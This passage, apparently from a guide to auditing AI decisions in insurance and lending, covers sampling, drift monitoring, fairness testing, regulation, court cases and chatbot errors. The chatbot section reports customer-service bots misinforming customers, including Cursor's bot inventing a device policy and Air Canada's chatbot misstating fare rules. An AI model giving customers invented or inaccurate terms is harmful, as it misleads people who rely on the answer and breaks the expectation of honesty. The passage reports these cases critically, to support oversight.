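The precision of the estimated error rate depends much more on the number of claims sampled than on the percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* objects that a firm may cut its audits from 10% of outputs to 5% as AI multiplies the volume, and still claim that people review its decisions. This criticism is fair when audits are meant to catch wrong decisions, but weaker when they are meant to measure how often the tool is wrong. If the tool paid 600,000 claims a year, a random sample of 1,500 would give almost the same interval. But an error rate of 0.8% would then mean 4,800 wrong payments, and reviewers would still correct only the 12 in the sample.

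A sample can stop being random by accident. NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft chapter of the handbook for state examiners, gives the example of an examiner who skips the files on the bottom shelf because they are awkward to reach. If those files all belong to one claims handler, the sample misses that person's work. The modern equivalent is a list that the company's programmers have filtered, perhaps leaving out claims closed without payment. The draft therefore advises examiners not to let the insurer choose the files, and to compare the insurer's lists with other records. For the same reason, the person who draws the invented insurer's sample should not be on the team that runs the claims tool.

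The same draft sets benchmark error rates of 7% for claims and 10% for other practices. In states that follow this approach, a higher rate creates a presumption that the insurer has a general practice of breaking the rules. The invented tool's 0.8% error rate is far below the benchmark, but a 5% rate would also be below it and would mean 6,000 wrong payments a year. NAIC warns that errors are not acceptable just because the rate is below the benchmark, and under some state laws every error is a violation.

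### When the sample contains no errors

A sample with no errors does not prove that the tool makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If the assessors find no errors in 300 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,200 errors in the 120,000 claims. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 claims without an error. The rule is also useful when a vendor reports that its tool made no mistakes in a trial. A perfect result on 50 claims is consistent with an error rate of almost 6%, and even that limit holds only if the vendor chose the 50 at random from claims like the insurer's own.

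### Sampling large and adverse decisions more heavily

A simple random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 6,000 of the 120,000 automatic payments exceed $10,000. A random 1,500 would include only about 75 of them, too few to measure their error rate well. The insurer could instead check 500 large payments and 1,000 small ones, choosing at random within each group. It then has to weight the results by the size of each group (all figures are invented):

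| | Large payments | Small payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 6,000 | 114,000 | 120,000 |
| Claims checked | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Error rate in the sample | 4% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Estimated errors in all claims | 240 | 684 | 924 |

The sample has 26 errors in 1,500 claims, an unweighted rate of 1.7%. The weighted estimate is 924 / 120,000, or about 0.8%. An insurer that forgot to reweight would report more than twice that rate, and might conclude that the tool had got worse when only the sampling had changed.

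Sampling a group more heavily makes sense when the group is small and its errors are costly, as with large payments, or when its errors harm the customer, as with reduced payments and refusals. However, this makes the estimate for the remaining claims less precise. In this example, each error found among the small payments represents 114 errors in the full set, so finding two or three more would noticeably change the estimated total.

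The inspector general's sample shows how large this effect can be. The investigators took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid burdening them. They sampled 31 of one insurer's roughly 66,600 eligible payment denials, so each case represented about 2,150 denials. For the five insurers with the fewest denials, each case represented about 140. The investigators estimated that 18.1% of 160,378 payment denials should have been approved, but the 95% interval runs from 11.7% to 26.8%. Most of the wrong payment denials in the sample came from staff mistakes or badly programmed systems, so the 18.1% is not an error rate for AI.

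### When the outcome comes late or never

The invented insurer can usually establish within weeks what it owed for a burst pipe, but a life insurer may wait decades to learn whether it judged an applicant's health correctly. Many American life insurers use accelerated underwriting, which lets applicants who appear healthy skip the medical examination and blood test. To check these decisions, an insurer can send a few of these applicants, chosen at random, through the full examination anyway (a random holdout), or obtain medical records after issuing the policy (a post-issue audit).

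Seeman and Herzog, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re, combined such checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes between 2013 and 2023. The fuller check put 81% of them in the same risk class. The other 19% includes people whose price class differed only slightly, people whom the faster process had judged too harshly, and applicants who lied. About 40% of the tobacco users in the data had not disclosed their habit. Better software cannot remove all of these errors, but an insurer can ask clearer questions or obtain better records.

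The measured error rate also depends on which check is used. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* reports agreement of 77% in random holdouts and 86% in post-issue audits. But the audits found more of the severe errors, and they implied that deaths would exceed those under full underwriting by 15%, compared with 12% for the holdouts. Blood tests detect tobacco use that doctors never recorded, while medical records reveal past illnesses that blood tests miss. Applicants can also withdraw when the insurer asks for an examination, and those with something to hide are probably the most likely to do so. A 2022 survey that Seeman and Herzog cite found that an average of 10% withdrew.

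Random holdouts are slow and intrusive for applicants. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), 59% of life insurers used them, while 14% used no checks before or after issuing a policy. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends several hundred to a thousand cases a year, with more from older applicants and larger policies, but adds that some insurers have no clear way to turn the results into better rules. It is hard for those insurers to justify asking applicants for blood samples.

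Errors are harder to measure among refused applicants. If the invented insurer refuses to cover a house with an old roof, it never learns whether that house would have produced a claim. Any new model trained on the insurer's records therefore learns only from applicants the old model accepted. Lenders have the same problem, because they can't observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

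The cheapest remedy is to have experts decide a random sample of the refused applications again. This exposes no customer to extra risk, and the experts can offer cover to applicants they think were wrongly refused. But it measures the tool's agreement with experts, who may share its bias against old roofs. They may also be less accurate than the tool, as the human underwriters were in the car lending experiment described earlier.

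Outside data come closer to showing how a refused applicant would have turned out. A credit agency's records may show that a refused borrower repaid a similar loan from another bank, and a shared claims database may show whether a refused householder later claimed from another insurer. However, people who found cover or credit elsewhere may differ from those who did not, and the other firm's terms may have been different. The firm also needs a lawful reason to look up someone it has refused, and many people would be unhappy to learn that an insurer was still tracking them.

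Approving a small random sample of refused applicants gives the best evidence but costs the most. For example, suppose the invented insurer refuses to cover houses when its underwriting tool estimates a 12% chance of a claim in the next year. It insures 400 of these houses, chosen at random, for a premium of $1,500 each, and the average claim costs $15,000. If the tool's estimate is right, claims will cost $1,800 per house and the insurer will lose about $120,000 before expenses. If only 24 of the 400 houses have a claim, the rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 8.8%. The tool's estimate would then be much too high, and the insurer would have been turning away profitable customers.

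The ethical objections to this experiment are modest in home insurance, because the 400 households gain cover and the others are refused, as they would have been anyway. Some people will still dislike a lottery between similar applicants, and the insurer should confirm beforehand that its regulator allows one. The experiment is riskier in lending, because a borrower who cannot repay is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. A lender could limit the harm by offering small loans to applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about people far below it. No firm should run the experiment in reverse by refusing good applicants at random.

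Most insurers could reasonably have experts decide cases again every year, run a small random trial near the cut-off, and check the results against outside data where the law permits.

### What complaints and appeals reveal

Complaints, appeals and reopened claims are easy to collect and often show exactly what went wrong. In one case from the inspector general's review, a clinic disputed a denied payment for radiation therapy and sent a screenshot of the insurer's own authorisation. The insurer found that its system had misread the authorised dates and corrected the error. The review also led an insurer to notice that its system had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for a $108 physiotherapy claim, a fault that may have affected 163 other payment requests. A firm should search for similar cases whenever it confirms an error, however small the sum.

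Counting complaints is a poor way to measure the error rate, however, because many underpaid households don't know what they were owed under their policy, and overpaid households have no reason to complain. If all 960 of the invented insurer's estimated errors were underpayments and 5% of those households complained, it would receive 48 valid complaints. Out of 120,000, that is an apparent error rate of 0.04%, a twentieth of the estimated 0.8%.

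The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, should not be applied to all denials when few of them are appealed. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for authorisation in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million. KFF reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and that insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

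A random sample narrows this range considerably. In 2019 insurers also overturned more than 80% of appealed denials, but based on the inspector general's sample from June of that year, an estimated 13.3% of denied requests met Medicare's rules, with an interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. As with the UnitedHealth figures, the denials that people appeal are probably the least justified ones. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

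Appeals also left most of the errors uncorrected. In that week, insurers refused an estimated 1,631 requests that met Medicare's rules. Within three months they had reversed about 343 of those refusals, or roughly one in five, mostly after appeals.

More recent figures show how much overturn rates vary. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the setting at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in three markets.

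| Requests | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, 2025 | Not required to publish | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, seven large insurers, 2025 | Not required to publish | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans, eight large insurers, 2025 | Not required to publish | 43% |

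Appeal rules differ between markets, so the table can't show whether marketplace insurers make better decisions than Medicare Advantage insurers. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully at the appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic review. Insurers in all three must publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so a published overturn rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Rates also differ between insurers for the same type of care. According to the American Hospital Association, some insurers overturned 14% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and others overturned 86%.

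None of these overturn rates separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not. A firm can separate them in its own records by marking each complaint, appeal and reopened claim with the tool and version involved. The NAIC's draft questionnaire includes a question on whether insurers identify and track complaints that result from AI, so an insurer may need these records anyway. The firm should also have two assessors re-decide a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, because most of the customers whom the appeals process failed to help did not appeal.

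## Detecting decline over time and unequal treatment of customers

The hypothetical claims tool's error rate of 0.8% is an average over one year and all customers. The rate could double next year, and it could already be several times higher for some groups of customers than for others. The insurer therefore has to measure the rate repeatedly and compare it across groups.

### What has changed

Drift is the decline in a model's performance as the cases it is used on become less like those it was built on. When results get worse, the insurer needs to find out what changed, because the remedy depends on the cause.

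Sometimes the cases a tool handles change. Suppose the invented insurer, which has always sold through suburban agents, starts selling on a price-comparison website and attracts many owners of city flats. The claims tool was trained mostly on claims from detached houses and on few claims for leaks through a neighbour's ceiling.

Sometimes the same facts start to predict a different outcome, which statisticians call concept drift. If flooring prices and plumbers' wages rise by 15%, a photograph of a ruined kitchen looks the same, but the tool's repair estimate is now too low.

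The tool can also change while customers and costs stay the same. For example, the vendor of the fraud tool issues its quarterly update, and a claim that would have scored 40 last week now scores 60. This is not strictly drift, but it looks similar in the monthly figures.

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends first ruling out a change in the cases, for instance by matching recent cases with similar older ones, and then tracking the model's errors over time. If the errors grow even on matched cases, the relationship between facts and outcomes has probably changed. Analysts should also do this for separate segments, since a tool's errors on flats may grow sharply while its average error barely changes.

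A software update is easier to check. The insurer can keep a file of 500 closed claims and run them through the tool after every update. The claims never change, so any difference in the output comes from the tool. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) suggests running a simpler method alongside the model. For the claims tool, this could mean multiplying the damaged area by prices from a fixed list. If both estimates are below the repair bills, prices have probably risen, but if only the tool's estimate is too low, the tool is more likely at fault.

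### Why the warning can come years late

Most of these checks depend on knowing the right answer, and for some claims nobody knows it for years. If a visitor slips on a householder's icy steps, the injury claim may stay open for three years while lawyers argue. Suppose a tool estimates the cost of each injury claim when the claim opens, and begins to underestimate disputed claims by 20%. Simple claims settle within a year at about the expected cost, so the first year's results look fine. By the time the disputed claims settle, the tool has underestimated two more years of them, and the insurer may therefore have set its premiums too low.

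Comparing claims at the same age shortens the delay. The insurer can compare how far handlers have raised the estimates on this year's claims after six months with how far they had raised last year's by the same age. The comparison is rough, because handlers may simply have become more cautious.

Fraud tools have a similar problem. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, point out that a fraud model for online payments may drift, flagging more honest customers when a popular item is on sale or missing more fraud during an attack. Before outcomes are known, their system detects unusual patterns and lists the events and features that help explain them. They tried it on more than 22 million transactions, and experts found the alarms useful. All three worked for Feedzai, which planned to put the system into its fraud software.

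A person must still interpret an early alarm. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) explains that, without known outcomes, monitoring a model's inputs cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one.

### The population stability index

Lenders have long used the population stability index to check whether the mix of scores has moved, because they can calculate it before any borrower has repaid or defaulted. For each band of scores, let e be the share of cases expected from an earlier period and a the actual share now. Then:

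index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, the index is 0. By custom, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as a minor change and a value above about 0.25 as a major one.

Suppose the invented insurer's fraud tool used to put 50% of claims in its low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high band, and now puts 40%, 30% and 30% there:

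| Fraud score | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06, which does not trigger an alarm. Yet the high band has grown by half, from 40,000 claims a year to 60,000. If every claim in that band goes to a handler, the change could add 80 reviews a working day to the present 320. The insurer should set a separate limit for each band, especially for bands that lead to human review or a refusal.

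The customary limits also do not depend on the number of cases. With ten bands and only 100 claims, chance would produce an average index of about 0.09 even if nothing had changed. With the invented insurer's 16,700 monthly claims, the average index produced by chance would be close to zero, so an index of 0.06 certainly reflects a real change.

A low index is also weak reassurance because economic conditions can change without affecting it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a scorecard for collecting overdue debts, which may remain stable while inflation or higher interest rates leave borrowers less able to pay. Similarly, if repair costs rose, the claims tool would underpay more households every month, even though the photographs and the mix of estimates would look normal and the index would stay near zero.

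### Control charts for the error rate

The insurer has to keep checking payments to detect that kind of decline. A control chart plots the errors in each new random sample against the range that chance would normally produce.

Suppose assessors check 500 random automatic payments a month, which takes slightly more than one full-time employee. At the usual error rate of 0.8%, they find 4 errors on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much that count varies by chance, is √(500 × 0.008 × 0.992), or about 2. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 10 errors. A more sensitive rule uses two, or 8 errors.

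| Alarm at | False alarms if the rate stays at 0.8% | Average wait if it rises to 1.2% | Average wait if it doubles to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | One every 20 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 errors | One every 10 years | 12 months | 3½ months |

The tool makes 10,000 automatic payments a month, so a doubled error rate means 80 more wrong payments each month. The lower limit is better here because waiting for 10 errors instead of 8 would let through well over 100 extra wrong payments, while a false alarm every 20 months might take a few days to investigate. It would be a poor choice for a firm with 50 such charts, because staff would get two or three false alarms a month and soon stop taking them seriously.

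A slow decline can stay below both limits for months. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. Each month the analyst subtracts an allowance, say 5, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. Four months with 6, 7, 6 and 7 errors would not set off an alarm at 8, but they would take the running total to 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the insurer could set an alarm for the total at 6.

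*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect when a model's stated probabilities stop matching outcomes. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an insurer could use it on a rented fraud tool, although the published application was to image classification. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) describes a technique for some models that detected changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes better than a chart of errors did, in both simulations and real data. However, it uses the model's internal parameters, which a vendor may refuse to disclose.

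### Three tests of unequal treatment that can disagree

Proxy discrimination occurs when a tool that does not use a protected characteristic, such as race, still disadvantages a group because it uses something closely related, such as neighbourhood. Some people reserve the term for cases where the input predicts losses only because it is linked to the protected characteristic. Deleting race from the data does not prevent proxy discrimination under either definition, because a model can combine several ordinary inputs to predict race fairly accurately.

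An insurer can compare groups by approval rate, by error rate, or by price relative to expected cost. In the invented example below, a "good risk" is an applicant who meets the insurer's own standards for acceptance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good risks | 900 | 700 |
| Good risks approved | 810 | 630 |
| Bad risks approved | 10 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 82% | 66% |
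| Share of good risks refused | 10% | 10% |
| Average premium | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Expected claims per policy | $840 | $1,200 |
| Premium per $1 of expected claims | $1.43 | $1.25 |

The tool approves Group B less often, although it refuses good risks at the same rate in both groups. Group A's members pay lower premiums than Group B's, but they pay more for each dollar of claims that the insurer expects to cover.

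Even the error rates can conflict. Half of the people refused in group A were good risks (90 of 180), compared with about a fifth in group B (70 of 340). When groups contain different shares of good risks, no adjustment to an imperfect tool can make all these measures equal between them.

The insurer has to choose a main test for each decision and record the reason, preferably before seeing the results. For refusals, the share of good risks refused is a sensible choice, though it requires the methods described earlier for estimating what would have happened to refused applicants. For prices, the premium relative to expected cost is a sensible starting point. The insurer should still explain a large gap in approval rates, because the "good risk" standard may be biased.

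### Estimating race or ethnicity

American insurers usually don't know their customers' race, so they have to estimate it before they can run any of these tests. One method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which a 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance attributes to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It starts with the share of each racial group among people with a given surname, then adjusts for first name and address:

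P(group | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the analyst scales the results to add to 100%. Suppose, ignoring other groups, that 40% of people with the customer's surname are Black and 60% are white. The customer's first name is 1.5 times as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the customer's area. The weights are 40 × 1.5 × 2 = 120 for Black and 60 for white, so the method gives a 67% chance that the customer is Black.

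The formula treats names and address as independent of one another within each group, which is only roughly true. It can also give wrong estimates for people who took a spouse's surname, were adopted, or belong to more than one group. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate often depends heavily on the address, and the method may count a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white.

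Wrong group labels can make a real difference in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the true rates are 82% for group A and 66% for group B, as in the example above. If a quarter of the people labelled B really belong to A, and a tenth of those labelled A belong to B, the measured rates would be about 80% and 70%. The gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to about 10. This assumes that the tool treats mislabelled people like the rest of their true group. If it penalises certain neighbourhoods, the measured gap can instead be larger than the true one, because the method also uses neighbourhood to assign the labels.

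Analysts can reduce the problem by weighting each customer by the estimated probability of belonging to each racial group, instead of assigning everyone to a single group, and by checking the estimates against customers who volunteer their race. They should use the estimates only to compare large groups and keep them out of systems that make decisions about individuals.

### Colorado's testing rules

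Colorado has gone further than most states towards requiring such tests, but it has not finished the rules. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, private motor and health insurers to have a system for determining whether their use of outside consumer data, and of models built on it, may discriminate unfairly by race. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) adds that insurers must remedy any unfair discrimination that quantitative testing detects. Insurers must also monitor models for drift, according to Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance actuaries.

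Colorado has never adopted standards for quantitative testing. Its 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate race or ethnicity with BIFSG (Troutman Pepper, 2023) and test every year for discrimination on that basis (Mayer Brown, 2023). On 10 June 2026 the state's insurance division reissued a bulletin under which insurers need not describe quantitative testing in their annual reports until the division adopts standards. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* notes that the rest of the regulation still applies.

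A Colorado motor insurer must therefore be able to find and correct racial discrimination, but there is no official test for it to pass. Treating the bulletin as permission to stop testing would be unwise. The 2021 statute behind the regulation also applies to home insurance, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023), so the invented home insurer would still have to obey it if it used outside consumer data in Colorado.

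### Is a difference unfair if expected losses match it?

Insurers generally answer no. Illinois law, for example, forbids unfair racial discrimination between risks of "essentially the same hazard", and two houses with different expected losses do not present the same hazard. There is also a serious economic argument. If an insurer charged the same for old and new roofs, owners of new roofs would pay for other people's claims. Some would leave for a cheaper competitor, raising the price for everyone else.

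Critics reply that expected losses can have unjust causes. A neighbourhood may have old pipes because lenders avoided it for decades, and higher premiums add to the harm its residents have already suffered. The loss records may also reflect the insurer's own conduct. If a fraud tool sends more Black customers' claims to investigators, the investigators will find more fraud among Black customers, and the new records will appear to justify the extra scrutiny.

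Colorado's statute takes a middle position. It treats a disproportionately bad outcome for a protected group as unfair when the outcome is worse than a reasonable correlation with losses and costs would explain.

The insurers' argument is strongest for pricing based on things that cause losses, such as the age of a roof. It is weaker for inputs that are only correlated with losses. An insurer that relies on such an input should check whether another predicts almost as well with a smaller gap between groups. The argument largely fails for claims payments, because two households with the same policy and the same damage are owed the same amount.

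### Earnest Operations and State Farm

On 10 July 2025, the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its student loans, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). One of its models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with an applicant's college. The state alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A college's average may help predict default, but a lender that uses it judges applicants partly on other students' defaults.

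The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had failed to test them for disparate impact, meaning greater harm to one group even without intent to discriminate. A model trained on reviewers' decisions can reproduce their biases, so human review may be a source of unequal treatment as well as a check on it. The state further alleged that a "knockout rule" automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes such rules as part of a three-stage process that Earnest had used since 2014. Earnest agreed to drop the default-rate input and the immigration rule, and to report regularly to the state. The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

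Federal lending rules have since moved in the opposite direction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, arguing that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination. Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lenders' models have sued, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed on 29 October.

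National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the rule ends banks' legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias, and that the two testing firms expect to lose business. But the Massachusetts settlement rested partly on state consumer protection law, which the federal rule did not repeal, so a lender that stops testing takes a considerable risk.

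In the leading insurance dispute, which is about claims, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that State Farm's algorithms subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. Wynn and a white neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day after the same storm. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer than the neighbour's and paid for less of the damage.

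The lawsuit also relies on a survey of about 800 Midwestern customers, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023) summarises:

| Experience of State Farm customers | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% |

The difference in paperwork would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the difference in speed less than 5%. State Farm objected that the survey might not have allowed for other influences, which is fair because Black and white customers may have had different kinds of damage. An insurer could answer the question much better by comparing similar claims in its own records.

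In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let the main one proceed under the Fair Housing Act. Kendall held only that the allegations were plausible. State Farm had also argued that the case would interfere with state insurance regulation, but Kendall did not see that danger at that point. This was partly because a complaint about how an insurer handles similar customers' insurance claims does not, on its face, require a court to decide whether prices match risks.

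In February 2024 another judge in the case wrote that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether any of the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". A good inventory of State Farm's tools would have settled the question quickly. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, and no court has found that State Farm discriminated. The legal basis may also change, since the federal housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed removing its own rules on disparate impact. However, the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act itself in 2015.

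The allegations suggest that an insurer can miss unequal treatment if it checks only whether payment amounts are correct. A payment that is correct to the dollar but four months late would not count as an error in the invented insurer's monthly sample. To find that kind of unequal treatment, the insurer also has to compare waiting times, requests for documents and abandoned claims.

### Who acts on each signal

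An alarm is useful only if a particular person has to respond to it and knows what they may change. The invented insurer could divide the work like this:

| Signal | Who acts | May do at once | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stability index or a score band passes its limit | Analyst who monitors the tool | Check more cases and find the input that moved | Change the score cut-offs |
| The error chart passes its limit | Claims manager responsible for the tool | Send more claims to handlers | Retrain the model or change its prices |
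| Old test claims give new results after an update | Manager of the vendor's contract | Delay the update or restore the previous version | Accept the update |
| A gap appears between groups | Compliance officer, with an actuary and a lawyer | Order extra review of cases in which a suspect input affected the outcome | Remove or replace the input |

The people closest to a tool can make it more cautious immediately, but they cannot on their own relax its controls or raise an alarm limit. Extra caution can still add work. If the claims manager stopped automatic payments above $10,000, handlers would have 6,000 more claims a year, or 24 a working day, and the manager would have to find the staff or decide which other reviews to drop.

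The compliance officer should use the suspect input to select cases for extra review, and never customers' estimated race, because selecting by estimated race would treat individuals differently by race. Removing an input from a pricing model may require a new filing with the state regulator, so the correction can take months. If the harm is serious, the firm may have to withdraw the tool in the meantime.

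Retraining needs approval because it can solve one problem and create another. A model retrained on recent claims may estimate repair costs accurately again but rely more on neighbourhood than the old one did. Before the retrained model goes into use, people who did not build it should repeat both the check on errors and the comparison between groups of customers.

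## Supervising chatbots and AI agents that deal with customers

No employee can check a chatbot's answer before the customer reads it, so an insurer has to do more of its supervision before conversations take place and search afterwards for errors that nobody reported.

### What goes wrong in a conversation

The most harmful error for an insurer's customers is probably a misstatement of what their policy covers. *DRN-5692721*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, Britain's free complaints service for financial customers, describes one such error. In 2025 a motorist, Mr C, asked the insurance intermediary BISL in a web chat whether he could drive a relative's car, just after his insurer had written off his own. The adviser said yes, but the policy covered driving other cars only for customers whose own car was still worth repairing. Mr C asked again, and a second adviser corrected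 the mistake. Both advisers appear to have been people, but a chatbot could easily find the general rule and miss the exception in the same way.

A chatbot can also invent terms. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a coding software company, told a developer that each subscription worked on only one device, but Cursor had no such policy (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). An insurer's chatbot might similarly invent a 30-day deadline for reporting a leak, and a policyholder who had missed it might never claim.

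Another risk is unlicensed advice. In Britain a firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise on insurance, and advice brings extra duties such as assessing whether a policy suits the customer. The law firm TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) warns that many firms call their recommendations "information", a label that gets harder to defend as systems tailor their answers to the customer. Explaining what a policy covers is information, but if a customer asks whether to take the cheaper policy, a chatbot built to be helpful may well respond with advice.

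Complaints are easy to miss because customers often don't use the word "complaint". Someone who types "I've asked three times and I'm still out of pocket" is probably making one. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a message to a chatbot may start a legal process, such as a dispute over a transaction, even if the chatbot fails to send it to the right department. The firm can then miss a deadline it didn't know about.

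Chatbots also miss signs that a customer is ill, bereaved or short of money. For the Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025), 190 mystery shoppers tried the web chats of ten British banks and lenders:

| Shoppers who felt that | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| the chat picked up signs of financial difficulty | 57% | 73% |
| the chat picked up signs of vulnerability | 31% | 50% |
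| they could be confident about the next steps | 54% | 82% |

These are shoppers' impressions. Many of the chatbots worked from menus, so a newer generative chatbot might do better. On the other hand, the shoppers were unusually comfortable with technology. Human agents seemed to miss half the signs of vulnerability, so a firm that transfers vulnerable customers to employees must also train those employees to notice the signs.

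Failing to transfer a customer to an employee makes all the other errors worse, because the employee might have corrected them. One shopper had to rephrase a question or pick from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a live agent.

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the FCA that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. But complaints are as poor a guide to chatbot errors as to underpaid claims, and a customer may not know that an answer came from AI.

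### When a firm has to stand by the answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of the first purchase, but did not get the refund.

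In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal adjudicator Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, over incorrect information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. He found the airline liable even though the chatbot had linked to the correct page, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

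The ruling is a limited precedent, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and about an airline. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce its contract terms, which an insurer surely would. Rivers also decided the case on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care, so a firm with good evidence of testing might have a better defence. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects an English court to reason in much the same way, but leaves open how much oversight of a generative chatbot counts as "reasonable".

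British customers can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which takes a different approach. In *DRN-6139574*, a dispute over legal expenses insurance, the ombudsman explained that the service does not make a firm honour a mistaken statement, but expects the firm to put the customer back where they would have been without the mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a householder that the policy covers a $5,000 kitchen floor. If the householder would have replaced the floor anyway, the mistake caused disappointment but perhaps no financial loss. If they chose the expensive floor because of the answer, the loss may be substantial.

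Under the same principle, a firm can sometimes be made to provide the cover it wrongly described. In Mr C's case, the ombudsman noted that the service can order an intermediary to accept liability if it wrongly led a customer to believe they were insured. This makes sense because a driver who knew the truth could have bought other cover or stayed off the road. Mr C had not driven the relative's car, and the ombudsman considered BISL's offer of £80 fair.

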